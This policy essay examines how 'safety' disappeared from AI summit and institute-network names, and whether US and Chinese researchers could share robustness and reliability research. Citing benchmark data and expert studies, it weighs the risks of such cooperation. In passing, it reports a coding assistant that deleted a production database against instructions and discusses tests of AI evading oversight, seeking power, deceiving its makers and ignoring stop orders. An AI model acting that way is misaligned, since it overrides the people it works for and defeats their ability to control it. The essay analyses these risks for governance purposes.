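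### Other explanations

All four levels introduced earlier (names, texts, agendas and work) changed, but some changed more than others, and each change has causes other than the choice of words.

| Level | Documented change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Safety" left the summits' titles in 2024 and the network's in 2025 | Hosts' priorities; the new government in Washington |
| Texts | "Safe" and "risk" were gone by New Delhi, as were "inclusive" and "governance" | American opposition to global rules; India's focus on access |
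| Agendas | Severe-risk thresholds disappeared from summit texts; risk models became an open question | The same, and a decision to begin with easier tests |
| Work | The network issued guidance and announced no new joint test | Shortage of money and staff; the move towards agents |

The most obvious alternative explanation is the change of government in Washington. The Trump administration had criticised AI safety and renamed its own institute six months before the network changed its name. The July guidance also shows American influence on the network's work, since it builds on a NIST draft. The timing fits the summits less well, because governments had dropped "safety" from the titles and put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety while Joe Biden was still president.

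**Host countries** choose a summit's themes. Britain wanted to discuss the most advanced models, and South Korea added innovation and inclusivity. France was looking for investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS. India arranged its summit around "People, Planet, and Progress", and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the series as broadening step by step from existential risk to AI's practical effects. On this account, the hosts' interest in other topics caused the word "safety" to fade, rather than the reverse. Ravindran's remark that India chose its framing deliberately is more direct evidence for this explanation than any evidence for the others.

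Budgets could explain some of the network's choices. Its guidance repeatedly refers to evaluators with limited resources and leaves open what they should do first. Uplift studies need human volunteers and often weeks of supervision, whereas an automated test can run overnight. An institute with little money might therefore start with automated tests even if its name included "safety". None of the network's documents gives its spending before and after the renaming, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

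Even if these explanations are right, the wording may also have had an effect. A title can influence which officials attend a meeting and what they think they can put on its agenda. Once "interpreting tests of advanced systems" is no longer on the list of priorities, a civil servant who wants to work on it has to argue for it again. This mechanism is plausible, but no participant has described it happening.

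### What would show that the wording itself mattered

The negotiating drafts would be the best evidence about the summits. The file from the Council of the EU shows that at least one draft existed before 10 February 2026. If that draft contained "safe" or "AI Safety Commons", and governments' comments on it survive, the comments could show which government asked for the change and whether it made the change a condition of signing. A comment such as "we can accept the Commons if the title does not mention safety" would be strong evidence that the word, rather than the content, decided the outcome.

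The Trusted AI Commons is close to a test of this kind. It kept its safety tools and had "trusted" in its title, but still did not get American support. One case cannot settle whether new vocabulary helps win support, because the United States may have objected to an Indian secretariat or to shared rules of any sort. But it suggests that a government with such objections will not drop them just because a title has changed.

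Lists of the network's planned tests from before and after December 2025 would be the most useful evidence of the new name's effect. The name would have done harm if members had cancelled a test of loss of control because it no longer fitted the network's title. Evidence of a benefit would be a new member that had refused to join a "safety" network, or a company that agreed to share a model only after the renaming. There is no case of such harm or benefit on the public record.

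Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, with the same American president in office. If the United States signs a voluntary text that restores "safety" and avoids global governance, the word was probably never the obstacle to American support. The word was the obstacle if American negotiators accept everything else in a draft and ask only for "safety" to be removed.

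## Is robustness and reliability research easier for rival countries to share?

The institute network dropped "safety" from its name, but China is still not a member. Supporters of "robust" and "reliable" can still argue that rival countries can work together on the research itself, because robustness and reliability are technical and uncontroversial subjects. This argument assumes that both sides want AI systems that work, that the findings are already largely public, and that sharing them gives no military advantage.

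### How well the premises hold up

People want AI that works. Rabanser and colleagues cite a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. They also describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's production database after being told not to, which would upset a Chinese company as much as an American one. But a government that wants its own systems to work doesn't necessarily want its rival's to work. The US government may want Chinese banking software to be reliable, because a failure could spread through financial markets, but still want Chinese missile guidance to be unreliable.

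Much of the research is also public. Rabanser and colleagues published the formula for every measure they used, so a laboratory in Beijing can repeat the work independently. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign authors.

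Talks about published research are less risky because they give little away, but experts might learn more if they could also discuss unpublished results (Guest and Williams, 2024, *Topics for track IIs*). Talks limited to published research can still help participants compare methods and find out what the other side takes seriously.

The premise about military advantage is the weakest, because more reliable and robust systems are often more useful, including in weapons. Suppose an AI agent needs to complete 40 steps to break into a power company's network and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 45% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, even though the agent has learned no new methods of attack. If unreliability is what keeps armed forces from using capable agents, sharing reliability research may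 help a rival start using them.

Some reliability research makes weapons safer without making them deadlier. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because both countries gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Improving a missile's guidance system is also reliability engineering, but no government would want to share that work with an enemy, because it makes the missile more likely to hit its target.

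### What the study of rivals compared

Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks that a government takes when it works with a rival on AI safety research. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose sensitive information, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

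They rated these risks for four areas of research where governments or experts had already begun to cooperate or had proposed to.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
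| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The parties can agree in advance what an inspector may learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. The main danger is that a rival helping to design the checking system might leave itself a way to cheat. Developing the system in the open and paying people to find flaws would reduce this danger.

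**Protocols** are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what experts already know, so they score lowest for risk. They can still become political, and governments and companies have used standards bodies to promote their own interests.

**Infrastructure** includes shared computers and software for research. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model.

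**Evaluations** test what a system can do, and testers often have to find ways to get the best performance from a model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Such techniques help developers as much as they help testers. Tests of cyberattack or weapons skills may also require secret knowledge.

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols were less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not think governments should avoid the other two. The institute network has run several joint evaluations, but among partners rather than rivals. The paper's ratings are expert judgements of risk only, so they don't show which area would bring the most benefit. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese team might have worried more about inspectors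 in its data centres.

### Where robustness and reliability would fall

The study has no separate category for robustness or reliability, but it covers parts of both. It includes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification and would be a very strong form of reliability. Bucknall and colleagues consider existing verification methods severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents. They also recommend research on whether evaluations can be trusted, for example when a model has already seen the test questions in training.

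Applying their four risks to some typical projects gives mixed results. The placements in this table are inferences, not ratings from the study.

| Shared project | Closest area in the study | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A standard way to report how often agents fail | Protocols | One side tilts the standard in its favour |
| A test of how rewording affects public chatbots | Evaluations, without sensitive content | Little, if both sides already have the models |
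| A training method that makes agents fail less often | None | More capable agents on both sides |
| A search for weaknesses in AI that runs a power grid | Evaluations, with sensitive content | The rival learns where to attack |

A government that agreed to share "robustness and reliability research" could therefore be agreeing to almost nothing or to a serious security risk, and it would need to see the list of projects to know which.

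### The topics proposed for Track II talks

In proposals written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Guest and Williams looked for topics that experts from rival countries could discuss without spreading dangerous know-how or revealing how advanced their own country's AI was. Most of their suggestions concern governance, such as how companies audit models before release or which AI risks need international rules.

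On technical subjects, they favour methods that make AI safer without making it much more useful. They name three.

- Multi-agent safety is about preventing harm when several AI systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" on financial markets in 2010.
- Power aversion is about stopping a system from acquiring money or influence that it was not told to seek.
- Anomaly detection is about noticing when a system receives strange inputs or behaves oddly.

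An engineer might count anomaly detection, and perhaps multi-agent safety, as reliability work. Power aversion belongs to the study of misalignment and loss of control. It is also one of the safest topics to share, because avoiding power may make a system less capable.

Their advice on evaluations points the same way. They would rather see rivals share tests of whether an AI system can evade human oversight than tests of whether it can help to build a biological weapon. It is hard to see how a country could turn an AI system's ability to escape its own operators against an enemy, whereas instructions for drawing out weapons knowledge are useful to anyone who wants the weapon. (Guest and Williams accept that tests of evasion carry some risk too, since they can help people to build more independent agents.)

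Some of the technical subjects that are easiest to share, judged by how little they add to capability, are ones that the terms "robust" and "reliable" tend not to cover. This complicates the argument that rivals should start with reliability. Companies already work hard on reliability because customers pay for it, and a rival would want the results for the same reason.

Guest and Williams mention robustness mainly as something to be careful about. If a country reveals that the AI in its critical infrastructure is not robust, its rivals will know what to target. Methods for preventing misuse can cause a different problem. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. A technique that stops users from getting round a model's refusals would protect refusals to discuss politics just as well.

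### Do robustness scores simply follow capability?

The objection that robust systems are also more capable can be partly tested. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score, which combined its results on ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, as the capability score.

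Every safety score was adjusted so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

| What a high score means | Benchmark or method | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
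| It copes with typos, paraphrases and similar tricks | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| It resists jailbreaks that another AI model writes and refines | TAP | −42.8% |
| It recognises confusing but unaltered photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| It resists images that an algorithm has altered to fool it | PGD | −41.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

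For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some robustness tests were therefore nearly indistinguishable from tests of general ability and others were not, depending mainly on whether the test used a fixed set of hard examples or an active attack. Fixed examples that fooled an older model tend to get easier as models improve, but an attacker can keep looking for new ones.

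Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that this allows "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. They also mention the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. In an international programme, a project called "robustness" could turn out to be capability research that both governments would have funded anyway.

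The choice of metric can matter as much as the research topic. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its success, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language benchmark. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and success, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the Brier score for predictability, which makes up a third of their overall reliability score:

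score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that succeeds on 80% and always reports 80% scores 0.84. Both agents' confidence matches their overall success rate but gives no indication of which tasks they will fail, so the improvement comes entirely from accuracy. Below 50% accuracy, the score of such an agent falls as accuracy rises. This does not undermine the Princeton team's finding that reliability has improved slowly, because if part of the measured gain is really a gain in accuracy, the other aspects of reliability have improved even more slowly. The team also reports calibration separately, which a joint project could use instead.

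The 2024 results cover older models, such as Llama-3 70B, and later research on attacks is mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of a reward model, which grades other models' answers. The middle-sized one was generally the most robust, and inserting a sentence into the text fooled the larger models more often. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports Ren and colleagues' finding that models that perform better on ordinary data don't necessarily perform better under attack. It also finds that giving a model more computation per question can greatly improve its resistance, if its training has prepared it to apply security rules. The paper's experiments mostly used small models that handle both images and text.

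*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, at least for one kind of attack. The researchers gave 21 language models a few labelled examples of a task, then flipped some of the labels. Models that could not do the task properly even with correct labels had almost no robustness. Among the rest, those with more capacity were more resistant. Whether robustness follows capability depends on the attack and the model, so a government can't assume either answer for a project it has not examined.

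None of these studies settles whether sharing robustness research would help a rival's military. They show whether more capable models are more robust, but not whether methods for improving robustness make a model more capable. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that training a model to resist attacks can even make it worse on ordinary data. This is a reason to share such methods. But a drone that ignores decoys is a better weapon even if it does no better on a mathematics test, so a low correlation with general capability does not prove that research is safe to share with a rival.

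### Two shared agendas that kept the word "safety"

Chinese and Western experts have repeatedly written joint agendas with "safety" in the title, which suggests that the word does not make cooperation between rivals impossible.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from universities and AI companies and people from governments and civil society. It combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report and from earlier agendas by institutions such as the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and NIST. The text was revised over several rounds of comments and was meant to include the different terms that researchers use.

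The agenda's three parts cover how to build trustworthy systems (development), how to measure their risks (assessment), and how to monitor them and intervene once they are in use (control). Reliability and robustness belong mainly to development, so they are part of a safety agenda rather than a replacement for one. An engineer who cares only about reliable products can work on development while a colleague who worries about loss of control works on another part.

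The August 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, had contributions from several Shanghai AI Lab researchers and from people at the British, South Korean and Japanese institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's IT ministry. Dan Hendrycks of the US-based Center for AI Safety, one of Ren's co-authors, also contributed.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track II meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Their statements are short lists of joint demands rather than research plans. The Beijing statement of March 2024 listed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its makers. Guest and Williams note that its signatories included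 people from Chinese AI companies. The Venice statement later that year proposed emergency agreements between countries, a framework for developers to show that their models are safe, and independent research on safety and verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as a reason for including verification in their study.

Neither statement has a heading for reliability or robustness. Scientists from rival countries have therefore agreed on the subjects that the word "reliable" would leave out. They spoke only for themselves, though, and enforcing red lines is harder for a government than signing a statement about them is for a professor.

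Agreeing on a statement also takes less cooperation than doing joint research. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties accept common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Singapore Consensus and the Dialogues' statements were written jointly, but as research plans they are coordination. It is unclear whether either has led to experiments that institutions in rival countries fund and run together. A shared budget or a jointly written test would be better evidence of collaboration than another edition with more contributors.

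### Would clearer terms help?

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed a standard taxonomy that would define "AI security" and explain how it relates to safety, alignment, control, robustness and reliability. They suggest creating an online glossary that editors update, running workshops and surveys on how different groups use the terms, and checking laws for unclear terms. They would also test whether the new definitions improve people's understanding, which few glossary projects do.

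The experts they consulted ranked the taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance, difficulty and how much others are already doing. It is therefore an easy improvement but not an urgent one. They also did not design it specifically for rival countries, and their most important priority was a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI.

Gekker and colleagues also warn against standardising too early, and say some disputes over terms reflect real disagreements. If one official thinks safe AI must not criticise the government and another considers this censorship, a glossary can record their disagreement but not resolve it.

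Parallel definitions, like those from Brookings and Tsinghua, let each side define a term in its own way. This works for discussion, but two laboratories comparing results need a single rule for what counts as a failure.

Governments could avoid much of the problem by listing specific tests instead of labels. For example, two laboratories might give an AI agent a long office task, order it to stop at a random moment, and count how often it takes another action. They would not need to agree on whether this measures reliability, safety or control. The test would also reveal little about weapons, and it measures whether the agent stops when told to rather than how skilled it is.

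Rival countries would still have to agree on a pass mark. If an agent stops correctly in all 200 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The laboratories could also report how closely the results track general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, so that each government could see whether the work was making agents more restrained or just more capable.

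The hardest negotiation would then be over which problems to list. A government that does not want to discuss loss of control could leave out the stop test without objecting to any terminology, and outsiders might find that omission harder to notice than the absence of the word "safety" from a title.
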